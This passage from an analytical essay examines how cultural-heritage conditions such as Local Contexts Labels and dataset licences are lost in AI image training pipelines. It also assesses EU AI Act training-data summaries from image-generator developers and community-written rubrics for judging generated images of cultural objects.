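Suppose a museum's website shows a photograph of a woven cloak with two Labels from the cloak's community, TK Attribution and TK Non-Commercial. Visitors can see the icons and read the text, but the image file probably contains neither Label. Dataverse's *LocalContexts Integration*, a guide for software that many research archives use, describes a typical arrangement in which the catalogue record stores the Hub project's web address and a script fetches the Labels when someone opens the page. A community can also download its Labels, but according to Local Contexts' *Working with Labels in the Hub*, they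 arrive as separate icon and text files.

Common Crawl generally saves pages without running their scripts, so its copy of the museum's page might include a link to the Hub but not the words of the Labels. A dataset builder who follows LAION's method then keeps only the image's address and alt text, which removes the link too. The training program receives the pixels and a caption such as "Woven cloak with patterned border".

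The museum could put the condition in the alt text, where it would survive scraping. But the model would learn "not for commercial use" as part of the description of a cloak, and any developer who replaced the alt text with machine-written captions would delete the condition. Printing the icon on the photograph would not help much either, because the model might learn to draw it.

Anderson and colleagues write that a Label carries a community's presence forward as a digital item circulates. This holds among museums and archives that connect their records to the Hub, but not in an ordinary web scrape. Dataset builders could fix part of the problem by adding one column for the permanent identifier that the Hub gives each project. Their software could then use the identifier to look up the Labels through the Hub's query interface before training.

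Changes in consent over time are a harder problem. Local Contexts' *Implementation in Publications* distinguishes a live link to the Hub, which updates when a community changes its Labels, from a downloaded copy, which does not. A trained model resembles the downloaded copy. If the community withdraws its permission after training, the developer can delete the photograph from the dataset, but the model has already learned from it. The First Peoples' Cultural Council (2026), which supports Indigenous languages in British Columbia, therefore asks for "free, prior, informed and continued consent", including before anyone deploys a model. Its advice is about language data, but the same reasoning applies to photographs.

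### What happens to binding licences

The closest large-scale evidence on whether conditions survive copying comes from licences for whole datasets. These licences should survive better than Labels because they are usually standard legal texts and hosting sites have a field for them.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 text datasets used to fine-tune language models. The team looked up the licence that each dataset's creators had chosen and compared it with the entries on three websites where developers find data. Hugging Face listed no licence for 69% of the datasets, Papers with Code for 70% and GitHub for 72%. The team's own search reduced the proportion without a licence to 31%, so in many cases the licence information existed but was missing from the websites.

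Hugging Face listed a licence for 569 of the datasets. According to the audit's published table, 309 of these (54%) were in the wrong category of permitted use. For 175 of the 309, the team could not find a licence from the creators. The paper's figure of 66% appears to include datasets for which Hugging Face listed no licence.

For communities that want to restrict the use of their heritage, the most relevant datasets are the 432 whose creators allowed only non-commercial or academic use:

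| Hugging Face entry | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some restriction on commercial use | 93 | 22% |
| No licence listed | 217 | 50% |
| Commercial use allowed | 122 | 28% |

Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook a project's code licence for its data licence. The same mistake would be just as likely with images, but the audit did not test that. In *The Data We Don't See*, Noh (2026) uses the audit's figures in an argument about art and cultural heritage without mentioning that they come from text data.

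*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces licences through 232,270 chains in which a dataset on Hugging Face was used to train a model and an application on GitHub then used that model. It uses the term "license laundering" for the stripping or replacement of legal rights and obligations along the chain. Either something without a declared licence acquires one downstream, or one category of licence replaces another.

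In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three items had no declared licence. Among the rest, licences that impose few conditions reached the application in 95.1% of cases, while each category of licence with stronger conditions survived in fewer than 7%. Share-alike licences, which require derived works to keep the same terms, survived in 739 of 15,678 cases (4.7%).

These totals combine text, code and images, but two of the study's examples come from computer vision. ImageNet-1K has no declared licence, yet 208 of the 243 models trained on it have one. Wukong100m consists of image-text pairs, so it is closer to the data used to train image generators. Its licence forbids commercial use and derivatives, but none of its 89 downstream models carries those restrictions.

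The survival rates should be interpreted with some caution. Jewitt and colleagues compared declared licences, not their legal effect, and lawyers disagree about whether a model has to inherit the terms of its training data, so losing a condition may not always have been a breach. Most developers choose a permissive licence anyway, so the 95.1% may include datasets and applications whose licences match without anyone having checked. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and the study covers popular ones. Models that disclose nothing could have higher or lower survival rates.

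Even so, Labels are unlikely to do better. A Label applies to a single item, has no legal force and is usually further from the data than a dataset's licence. Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders to supplement labels with contracts or controlled access. A museum could do this by requiring users to register and accept the community's conditions before downloading a labelled photograph. Anyone who broke those conditions would be in breach of contract, even if the photograph was out of copyright.

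Legal claims over training data also tend to favour copyright holders. Jewitt and colleagues describe Books3, a set of 196,640 pirated books that circulated under a permissive licence. A US court held that training on such books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A community whose ceremony appears in an 1890 photograph would have no comparable claim.

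### When fairness requires absence

Some communities want pictures of certain heritage to be missing from training sets, although the country audits treated missing pictures as a defect. If a society shows a mask only at funerals, even an accurate generated picture of it may be worse than no picture. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognises a right to maintain, control and protect cultural heritage, and control includes being able to refuse its use.

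Institutions often don't know what is in their collections. Christen (2015), in *Tribal Archives, Traditional Knowledge, and Local Contexts*, acknowledges this about Washington State University. The Ad Hoc Museum Collective's *Digital Collections and Indigenous Communities* describes how three women from the Confederated Tribes of the Warm Springs Reservation visited and explained the significance of some tapes. The university then took the tapes out of circulation and gave the women digital copies. A developer with billions of pictures doesn't receive visits like this, so it can't learn the significance of its images that way.

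Supporters of open access reply that if communities hold back their own pictures, the colonial ones remain, because their copyright has expired and museums have already put them online. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of one people, 900 made by outsiders and 100 by the community. If the community withdraws 60, its share falls from 10% to 4.3% (40 of 940). A model trained on the result would lean further towards the staged portraits that Hellmann found in Sora's output.

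Missing context can also make generated images less accurate. McMullan and Stasiuk (2025), in *How AI images are 'flattening' Indigenous cultures*, point out that Australia has more than 250 Indigenous languages, each tied to a particular people and place, but that pictures often reach a model without this information. They describe AI-generated stock images of "Indigenous Australians" with random, meaningless body markings, and suggest adding more specific information to training data. Doing so requires communities to share more information.

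The reply is strongest for pictures of everyday life. A community that wants to be seen in offices and kitchens as well as in ceremonial dress has good reason to publish them. The reply is much weaker for sacred material, because a more balanced dataset would not make a picture of it acceptable. The Passamaquoddy elders made this kind of distinction when they shared most of the songs but not all. Sharing also may not help, since attribution decay could mean that adding 60 pictures to a very large dataset has little effect.

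Creative Commons, the best-known advocate of open licensing, has accepted part of the case for refusal. It and Local Contexts jointly hold that heritage should be "as open as possible and as closed as necessary".

Even if a community refuses to let its own pictures be used, a dataset may still include an outsider's photograph of the same ceremony. Museums can take such photographs offline or restrict access to them, whatever their copyright status. A New Zealand audiovisual archive has gone some way towards this. In an announcement published by Scoop, it said that *kaitiaki*, the traditional guardians of Māori material, now have equal standing with depositors and copyright holders. But museums and archives cannot withdraw copies that have already spread.

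Even if every picture of the ceremony were removed from the training set, an image generator asked for it by name would still draw something, probably a mixture of other peoples' ceremonies. To prevent this, the developer would have to block the request, which would require knowing what the community wants to keep private. Some communities might supply a list of names, but others may restrict the names themselves.

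Communities can also share pictures without releasing them to everyone. The First Peoples' Cultural Council recommends that communities own the data and the resulting models, and that companies control access to both by permission. For images, this approach would resemble the Beyond Bias workshops. A community could improve its own version of a model without giving its pictures to every other developer.

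### What UNESCO and WIPO propose

The *Report of the Independent Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and Culture* appeared on 30 September 2025. UNESCO convened the group, which can only advise governments. A summary of the report lists the "exploitative extraction of cultural data" among the structural risks of AI, along with bias and the growing sameness of images and styles.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright, could produce binding rules on traditional cultural expressions, which include designs, ceremonies, masks and dances. Its member states are negotiating but have agreed on very little, so the draft in WIPO's *The Protection of Traditional Cultural Expressions* (2025) consists largely of rival options in square brackets.

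Under the strongest option on consent, a community would have the exclusive right to authorise or prevent the use of heritage to which its customary law restricts access, for instance because it is secret or sacred. For all other heritage, it would have rights to attribution, a fair share of the benefits and respectful treatment, but no general veto. States would also have to provide a procedure for communities that believe someone has used their heritage without free, prior and informed consent.

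A second option excludes anything in the public domain or widely known outside the community, which could remove much of what colonial photographers published. Under a third, states would only be asked to consider measures such as model contracts and voluntary codes.

The draft does not mention AI. One proposed definition of "use" includes making or selling a product developed on the basis of a traditional cultural expression, which might cover an image generator. But another article contains an exception for creative works inspired by such expressions, which developers would probably rely on.

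The member states are not close to an agreement. According to the advocacy group Third World Network, they reached no consensus on the proposed wording at the March 2026 session, and both draft texts went forward unchanged. The committee met again in September. At a side event that month, the legal scholar Margo Bagley warned that AI could make it harder to trace what knowledge holders had contributed, although she was speaking about medicine (WHO, 2026). WIPO's *Report on the Intergovernmental Committee on Intellectual Property and Genetic Resources* (2025) schedules one more session for spring 2027. In July 2027, the member states will decide whether to call a conference to conclude a treaty, continue the talks, or both.

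## The EU's training-data summaries: what disclosure now reveals

WIPO's member states are still negotiating, but Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act already requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The requirement also covers open models, and developers have filed summaries for several image generators.

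The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. All of them must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025.

### What developers must state

| Subject | What the developer must publish | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
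| Number of images | One of three bands: under 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, or more | The actual number |
| Languages | A description, with a focus on official EU languages | Proportions |
| Regions and demographics | A description, under certain conditions | Figures |
| Public datasets | Names and links of the large ones | Names of the others |
| Licensed data | Whether it has any, and of what type | Names of the licensors |
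| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | Names that are not public |
| Scraped data | Names of crawlers, dates, kinds of website, and the top 10% of sites | The other 90% of sites |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services | The amount |
| Synthetic data | Whether it used any, and which models made it | The amount |

Developers also have to describe how they respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content.

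The template mentions regions twice. In the general part, developers describe features of the data "such as national/regional or demographic specificities", but only if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. The wording for scraped data is stricter and requires developers to describe the content's "geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics" and the kinds of website it came from, with "websites of cultural heritage institutions" among the examples. Neither field requires a number, so a developer might comply by writing that its pictures come from all over the world.

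The thresholds exclude most small collections. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the data of its type that the developer took from public datasets. For a developer that took a billion images from public datasets, the threshold is 30 million, so the developer would not have to name SEA-VL's 1.27 million crawled pictures.

The Commission requires developers to list the top 10% of the websites they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A developer that took pictures from 200,000 sites would have to list 20,000, and a small museum would probably be among the other 180,000. Small companies have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is lower. The Commission recommends that developers answer questions about unlisted sites but doesn't require it. Developers don't have to list any sites for pictures from a ready-made collection such as Common Crawl,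 because the collection counts as a public dataset.

The Commission says these limits protect trade secrets. Developers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources or how they select images, so a summary need not reveal whether a CLIP filter removed many of the African pictures. They have to disclose least about licensed data, on the grounds that the rights holders already know about the deal. That reasoning often fails for heritage. Suppose a European museum licenses 50,000 colonial photographs of Cameroon to a developer. The museum knows about the deal, but the descendants of the people photographed do not, and the summary would show only that the developer licensed some images.

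### From five summaries to 80

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading the summaries. It divides the template into 242 checks, such as whether the company gives contact details. An answer scores 1 if sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, and important checks carry more weight. For example, if a check with a weight of 2 scores 0.5 and another with a weight of 1 scores 1, the result is (2×0.5 + 1×1) ÷ 3, or 67%.

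The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade combines accessibility and comprehension, and is meant to show whether people can use the document to enforce their rights. Checks that do not apply to a model do not count.

An extensive search in January 2026 found only four summaries and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. It found nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Bria 3.2 was the only image generator covered.

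| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Blankvoort and colleagues describe the totals as plain averages over eight sections, but a plain average would give Bria a transparency score of 92.5%, which is not the reported score. Longer sections probably count for more.

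Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which now publishes the grades online. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the situation on 7 August, five days after enforcement began. Its current list, *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), has 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. Microsoft published 12 of the 16 ungraded summaries, including some for old models such as Phi-1.

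By the lab's preliminary count, another 46 models should have a summary but do not. They include Google's Imagen 4 Fast, OpenAI's Sora 2 and four versions of FLUX.2, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs.

The summaries have improved less in quality than in number. Of the 64 graded, 27 received D+ or lower for usefulness and only 11 received B+ or higher. Small developers earned most of the best grades, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI never scored above C+ for transparency. In August the lab found that most developers named Common Crawl without specifying which snapshot they had used, so nobody could look up the pages. No developer had named the specific websites it crawled.

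These grades also depend on the companies' own answers. Maynard points out in the blog post *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that no outsider audits those answers.

### What a museum could learn from Adobe

Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers Firefly Image Model 5. Its grades, C+ for transparency and B+ for usefulness, are among the better ones for an image generator. A museum in Cameroon might want to know whether Adobe trained the model on photographs of masks from its region.

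| The museum's question | Adobe's answer |
|---|---|
| How many images are there? | More than 1 billion |
| Did any come from museum websites? | Yes, in limited amounts |
| Which museums? | Not stated; the only site named is Flickr.com |
| Which public datasets did Adobe use? | OpenImages v7, and others it does not name |
| Who licensed pictures to Adobe? | Not stated |
| How many pictures show Cameroon? | Not stated; the field for regional characteristics contains "N/A" |
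| Did any communities consent? | The template has no such field |

The name of the public dataset is probably the most useful answer, because the museum could download OpenImages and look for its masks, or count countries as Basu and colleagues did. But OpenImages has only about nine million pictures, less than 1% of the total.

Adobe says it searched selected sites, including museum websites, rather than using crawlers, and looked for pictures in the public domain or under a licence that gives up copyright. Many colonial photographs are in the public domain, so this care over copyright does not protect the people they show.

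Naming only Flickr may also be enough to satisfy the rule on websites, which covers the top 10%. If Adobe searched ten sites, it would have to name only one and could leave out every museum. For the private datasets, Adobe ticked "yes" and gave hardly any detail. AI Accountability Lab's *Adobe Firefly* (2026) gave that section a transparency score of 16.5%.

### How other image generators fill in the form

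Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) describes the top 10% of websites as a mixture of image hosts, social platforms, shops and regional portals, dominated by a few large platforms, but it has no list of websites. It says that country codes such as .jp, .de, .ru and .br are prominent and reflect a "broad geographic range". The codes it mentions belong to ten countries, none in Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or the Middle East. Web addresses are a poor guide to what a picture shows, but the summary still gives more information about coverage than most competitors do.

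In Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Image, the field for websites links to a page about Meta's crawlers. Meta does disclose that it used public posts from Instagram and Facebook, so a community that shares pictures of its festivals there at least knows those pictures may be in the training data.

Black Forest Labs states in its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) that it used no crawlers for FLUX 3. It bought data from suppliers under confidential agreements. If a supplier had independently collected pictures from museum websites before selling them, Black Forest Labs would not have to name the sites. A developer that buys such pictures rather than crawling for them can therefore report them in one of the least detailed parts of the form instead of one of the most detailed.

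The company also used public image datasets but entered "N/a" under large ones, meaning those that make up more than 3% of the public data. For this to be true, it must have used at least 34 datasets, because 33 datasets of 3% each add up to only 99%. That is possible, but a regulator could reasonably ask for the list. AI Accountability Lab's *FLUX.3* (2026) nevertheless gave the section on public data a score of 100%.

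Bria's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers FIBO, trained on 479 million licensed images. Bria says it records where each image came from and removes names and other identifying information from the training data. It may therefore know a good deal about provenance that it does not disclose. It also pays licensors according to their measured contribution to the generated pictures. Attribution decay makes this hard to justify for single images.

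The regional field shows how little the grades reveal about culture:

| Model | Transparency / usefulness | Answer on regional and other characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| FIBO | B+ / A+ | Diverse cultures and places, without figures |
| Firefly Image Model 5 | C+ / B+ | N/A |
| FLUX 3 | B / C | The model's purpose, but no regions |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | C+ / C | N/A |
| Muse Image | C / D+ | N/A |
| Midjourney V8 | D / D+ | "Large-scale and diverse", without figures |

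FIBO's A+ for usefulness is reasonable for a copyright holder, who learns that Bria licensed every picture. A researcher still cannot tell from the summary whether 10% of the pictures show Africa or 0.1%.

### Midjourney before and after the law

Midjourney is the best case for judging what mandatory disclosure adds. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranked it joint last with xAI, at 14 out of 100, while IBM came first with 95. Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report* gave the company zero on how it acquired its data because it had published nothing on the subject.

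Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), dated 17 March, outlines the sources of the company's training data: public datasets, its own crawling, licensed and purchased data, users' interactions with its models, and synthetic data. The total exceeds a billion images. Journalists who asked in 2023 why Midjourney showed Mexicans in sombreros did not have this information.

The details are still missing. Midjourney names no public dataset, and under crawled websites it lists the web address endings ".com, .org, and .net" rather than specific websites. It withholds the name of its crawler, citing confidentiality. A museum needs that name to block the crawler without blocking all others, including those of search engines.

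### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, examine models and order corrections. It can also fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

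On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving AI models, so training data may not have been the main concern. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, says that the Office is also investigating compliance with the duty to publish training-data summaries.

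A fine would take longer, because the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets companies see the file and respond to preliminary findings first. The Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template properly, but it will not investigate whether a particular photograph was in the training data.

Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might delay their summaries until 2027, the deadline for older models, by presenting new models as updates of old ones.

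### California and South Korea

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of items, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. It covers systems released since 2022, so older image generators get no extra time to comply. xAI sued shortly before it took effect, arguing that the law forced the company to give up trade secrets.

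California's AB 2013 has no field for regions or cultures either. Microsoft's EU summary includes several questions that AB 2013 covers but the EU template lacks, such as when training began and whether the data include copyrighted material, so one document may serve both laws. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), which may be its response to AB 2013, is much shorter than its EU summary and describes the data as a "proprietary mix".

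South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before fines. It requires companies to label AI-generated content, but it has no equivalent of the EU's public summary.

Noh nevertheless recommends Korea's wider approach to cultural data, which rests partly on this law, as a model for other countries. Noh argues that culture now depends on data infrastructure as much as on artists. Platforms based in California decide which Korean music and dramas foreign audiences see, and a model trained on K-pop can produce similar songs without the history and language behind them. Countries can influence what models learn, instead of leaving those decisions to outsiders, by digitising their archives, controlling how the archives are used in training and protecting creative workers.

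This goes further than disclosure because it gives a country something to negotiate with. But it is better suited to a rich country that holds its own archives than to one whose masks and photographs are in European museums. A government also may not represent every community within its borders. Some of the evidence is also wrong. Noh states that Korea's cultural exports of $13 billion in 2024 surpassed its semiconductor exports, which were more than ten times as large.

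### Secrecy and cost

Companies have two main objections to detailed summaries, which are that they would help competitors and that they are expensive to prepare.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that developers have little to hide, and that they all rely on essentially the same public data but do not want to admit it. If so, a competitor would learn little from a list of websites. How a company selects and filters the data is more likely to give it an advantage, and the template already protects that information. A list could still help copyright holders sue, which is a real cost to the company but also part of the law's purpose.

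On the objection about cost, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article, argues that if small developers can write good summaries, well-funded ones can too. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Bria licensed all its pictures and so had little to report. But anyone who has kept the image addresses can easily list the websites, and Buschek and Thorp, though outsiders, counted the sites in LAION-5B. Information about regions is harder to provide, since more than half of the English captions sampled from Re-LAION had no usable place name.

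Biga (2026) warns in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, that legal limits on data mining make it risky to digitise local archives and leave countries without models that reflect their cultures. But disclosure does not prevent anyone from digitising an archive. Biga also considers the EU's opt-out system balanced if its rules are clear, and museums can use such a system properly only if they know who is collecting their pictures.

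### Too coarse for culture

Critics object that the template does too little even for copyright holders. In *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025), the European Federation of Journalists complains that the Commission ignored repeated calls for more detail. For heritage, the more basic problem is that the template is mainly about copyright. In a reply to the European Parliament in July 2026, the European Commission (2026) said that the disclosure duty should support compliance with copyright law.

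In its explanatory notice, the Commission hopes that companies building products on a model will use the summary to assess the diversity of the data and protect cultural diversity. They cannot do this if the summary gives only "N/A". The Commission's *General FAQ* lists data protection, consumer protection, non-discrimination and freedom of science among the other rights that the summaries serve, but not cultural diversity. It is also unclear whether a community in Cameroon could invoke any of these rights, since the law refers to rights under EU law.

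The Commission's best reply is that the law requires only a summary. A list of a billion pictures would be useless to most readers. Companies could also put more in the existing fields than they do. SpeakLeash, for instance, used the optional comments in its summary for Bielik, a Polish language model, to mention legal texts from Poland and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. The AI Office could insist that companies give a proper answer about the geography of scraped data, without any change to the law.

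In *Recommendations*, Blankvoort and colleagues propose improvements including a central website for all summaries and more structured questions. None of their proposals concerns cultural coverage, but a structured question could help with that. The Office could ask developers to take a random sample of 100,000 captions and report how many they could assign to each country and how many they could not assign. A country with 0.1% of the captions would have about 100 in the sample, and developers could assign about 45 of them if only 45% named a usable place. These counts would allow a rough comparison between models without revealing suppliers or filtering methods. They would not show who took the pictures or whether the people in them had consented.

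## Community-written rubrics: judging the images instead of the data

A museum in Cameroon may never learn which pictures a company used to train its image generator, but it can prompt the generator for an image of a mask and examine the result. Testing the output this way is the main alternative to provenance rules.

For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues asked people from South Asia what was wrong with AI-generated pictures of their cultures. Participants described three kinds of harm: the models failed to recognise some cultural subjects, treated dominant groups as the default, and repeated familiar tropes. The researchers concluded that the models reproduced an outsider's view of South Asia.

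Interviews like these are hard to repeat for every new model. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried to turn such judgements into rubrics, checklists that other people or software can apply to new pictures.

### Six objects and 27 people

The researchers, most of them at Microsoft Research, worked with three communities that team members belonged to. Ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK discussed a guide cane and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. Eight people from Kerala discussed the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat also called a snake boat. Nine people from Tamil Nadu discussed the pallanguzhi, a board game played with shells or seeds, and the mridangam, a two-headed drum.

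They wrote the rubrics in four steps:

1. Participants considered up to 16 pictures of an object. Blind participants heard descriptions and usually brought a sighted friend or relative.
2. They decided whether each picture could be shown to the public, and explained why.
3. They named the features that a good picture needs.
4. The researchers turned these features into yes-or-no criteria, leaving out any that participants strongly disagreed about or considered less important.

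A picture passes only if it meets every criterion. Participants in all three communities cared whether the object would work and whether a viewer could mistake it for something else. A cane with a curved handle, for example, looks like a walking stick, which mostly sighted people use.

The team also asked the language model GPT-4o to write rubrics for the same objects. Its saree rubric was close to the community's, although it allowed silk where participants insisted on cotton. Its notetaker rubric required a screen, which is useless to a blind person.

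Participants contributed preferences as well as facts. Braille notetakers commonly have either an ordinary keyboard or a braille one. Blind participants preferred pictures with the braille keyboard because it emphasises touch, a preference that no record of training images could show.

### One drum and nine criteria

Johnson and colleagues found that added patterns were the main fault in the drums drawn by GPT Image-1, an OpenAI model from 2025. For example, the model might draw a mridangam that is correct except for a floral pattern carved around the body. They also used GPT-4o as an automated judge, and the last column shows how often it noticed a failure that a human annotator had found.

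| Criterion (shortened) | Does the picture meet it? | Failures GPT-4o noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Does not look like another drum | Yes | 82% |
| Barrel-shaped, with one end slightly larger | Yes | 85% |
| Body made of jackwood | Yes | 71% |
| No intricate patterns on the body | No | 18% |
| Heads made of goat, cow or buffalo skin | Yes | 31% |
| Raised black disc on both heads | Yes | 41% |
| Smaller disc on the smaller head | Yes | 50% |
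| Leather straps along the body | Yes | 14% |
| Lies horizontally | Yes | 88% |

The drum fails because it meets only eight of the nine criteria. GPT-4o would probably miss the pattern and, if it made no other mistake, pass the picture.

Some of these criteria are difficult for anyone to check, because a picture can show pale wood but can hardly show that it is jackwood or that the skin came from a goat.

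### How far GPT-4o agreed with people

The researchers generated 50 new pictures of each object, ten with each of five models. The team member who had led the work on an object's rubric checked every picture of that object by hand, and GPT-4o checked each picture five times. Only 44 of the 300 pictures passed the human check. GPT Image-1 produced 29 of these, including nine of its ten guide canes and eight of its ten pallanguzhi boards, but none of its snake boats passed. None of FLUX.1's pictures passed.

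GPT-4o's verdict matched the human one for 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object. That sounds good, but because most pictures failed, a judge that rejected everything would also have agreed with the human most of the time:

| Object | Human pass rate | GPT-4o pass rate | Agreement | Agreement if a judge rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
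| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Snake boat | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o did better than this simple rule only for the guide cane. For the mridangam, it approved about 76% of the good pictures and 15% of the bad ones. Since bad pictures were nine times as common, nearly two thirds of the pictures it approved were bad.

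GPT-4o could still reject most bad drum images because they usually had several faults, and noticing one was enough. This suggests that automated judging may become harder as generators improve. If a new model gets everything right except the pattern, the judge has to catch that one fault, and GPT-4o missed most pattern faults.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably judge better. Johnson and colleagues also did not try to optimise the judge. They suggest rewording criteria that the judge applies badly, but that might remove a feature the community cares about just because software cannot detect it.

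### Disagreement within a community

Participants disagreed about 33% of the workshop pictures, including 13% of those of snake boats and 63% of those of pallanguzhi boards. When the researchers applied the finished rubrics to the workshop pictures, the results matched the majority opinion for more than 80% of them. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak test because the rubrics came from the same workshop discussions.

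The Indian rubrics were also stricter than the participants behind them, who accepted 19 of the 64 pictures of Indian objects by majority vote. The rubrics passed ten. Part of the difference arises because the vote counted "needs improvement" as acceptance. Another likely cause is that the rubrics fail a picture for one missing feature, while a person may overlook a small mistake in an otherwise good picture.

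Written criteria can lose some of what participants meant. For each object, a second researcher who had not taken part in the workshops applied the rubric to the 50 new pictures. The two researchers agreed on every snake boat picture but on only 64% of the guide cane pictures. One criterion for the saree bans "heavy embellishments". Participants had accepted a decorated border, but the second researcher thought the rule excluded all decoration.

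Leaving out disputed features makes a rubric easier to use, but Johnson and colleagues warn that it can favour dominant views. They also acknowledge that they recruited a small sample through existing networks, consulted participants only once, and kept control of the final rubrics. Communities that controlled the process might make different choices.

Payment was uneven too. UK participants received £75 for a session of 45 to 90 minutes, while Indian participants received a 500-rupee voucher, worth less than £5, for two hours. Lower prices in India explain only part of that gap.

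The choice of participants also matters in other studies. *Jury Duty* (2026), which examines AI judges in culturally ambiguous cases, recruited ten annotators aged 24 to 30 who spent at least ten hours a week on social media from the country concerned. They may be good judges of current fashion, but an elder might notice different mistakes in a ceremony.

### CuRe and the banku problem

Six objects are too few to compare how models depict cultures across the world. In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) used Wikimedia's database to choose 300 cultural items from 64 countries, 50 each for food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people. Many of these items belong to the long tail of web data, the large number of subjects that each appear rarely.

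The researchers test how much detail a generator needs in its prompt. Banku is a Ghanaian food that the dataset classifies as a dumpling. In the study's example, the name alone produced a picture of a bank, and the name with "Ghana" produced a picture of a man. The picture looked like food only after the researchers added "dumpling", and a Ghanaian reviewer still considered it a generic dumpling.

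One of the scores compares pictures made from an item's name with pictures made from its category:

score = sim(I(name), I(category))

Here I(name) is a picture generated from a prompt such as "banku", I(category) is one generated from "dumpling", and sim is the similarity of their vectors. Pierogi, the Polish dumplings, scored 0.83 and banku 0.49. Rege and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the model has not learned what the item is.

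This scoring method needs no real photographs, so it takes little work, but its reliability depends on whether the category fits the subject. Banku, for example, is a soft ball of fermented maize and cassava dough. An accurate picture of it might look unlike the dumplings a model usually draws, and the score could then penalise the model for that accuracy.

To check their automatic scores, Rege and colleagues paid three people from each country to rate pictures of that country's items from 1 to 5. No automatic score had a correlation above 0.28 with ratings of how likely the picture was to be found in the rater's country. Correlations with ratings of similarity to real photographs were higher, at up to about 0.5. The team also tried Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, but it missed cultural details and, in one case, praised a picture of the Korean festival Chuseok for features that were Chinese.

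The study also found that Stable Diffusion models did especially well when the scoring model had been trained on LAION's data, as they had. Rege and colleagues suspect that this overlap inflated the models' scores, an effect they call "generative entanglement". They could identify the overlap because LAION had published its dataset. When GPT-4o scores pictures from GPT Image-1, outsiders cannot check whether the two OpenAI models share training data. A reliable automated test may therefore require developers to disclose some information about their training data, although such tests were supposed to replace that disclosure.

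### When editing makes a picture worse

Users who get a clichéd image can ask the model to correct it, so a fair test should include editing. *Exposing Blindspots* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested five families of open models on China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the US. The prompts covered 36 subjects, such as houses, weddings and doctors, in traditional, modern and unspecified periods.

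Prompts that named no country produced pictures most like those from prompts that named the US. This default is hard to detect by checking one picture at a time, because a picture of an American-looking chef is still a good picture of a chef.

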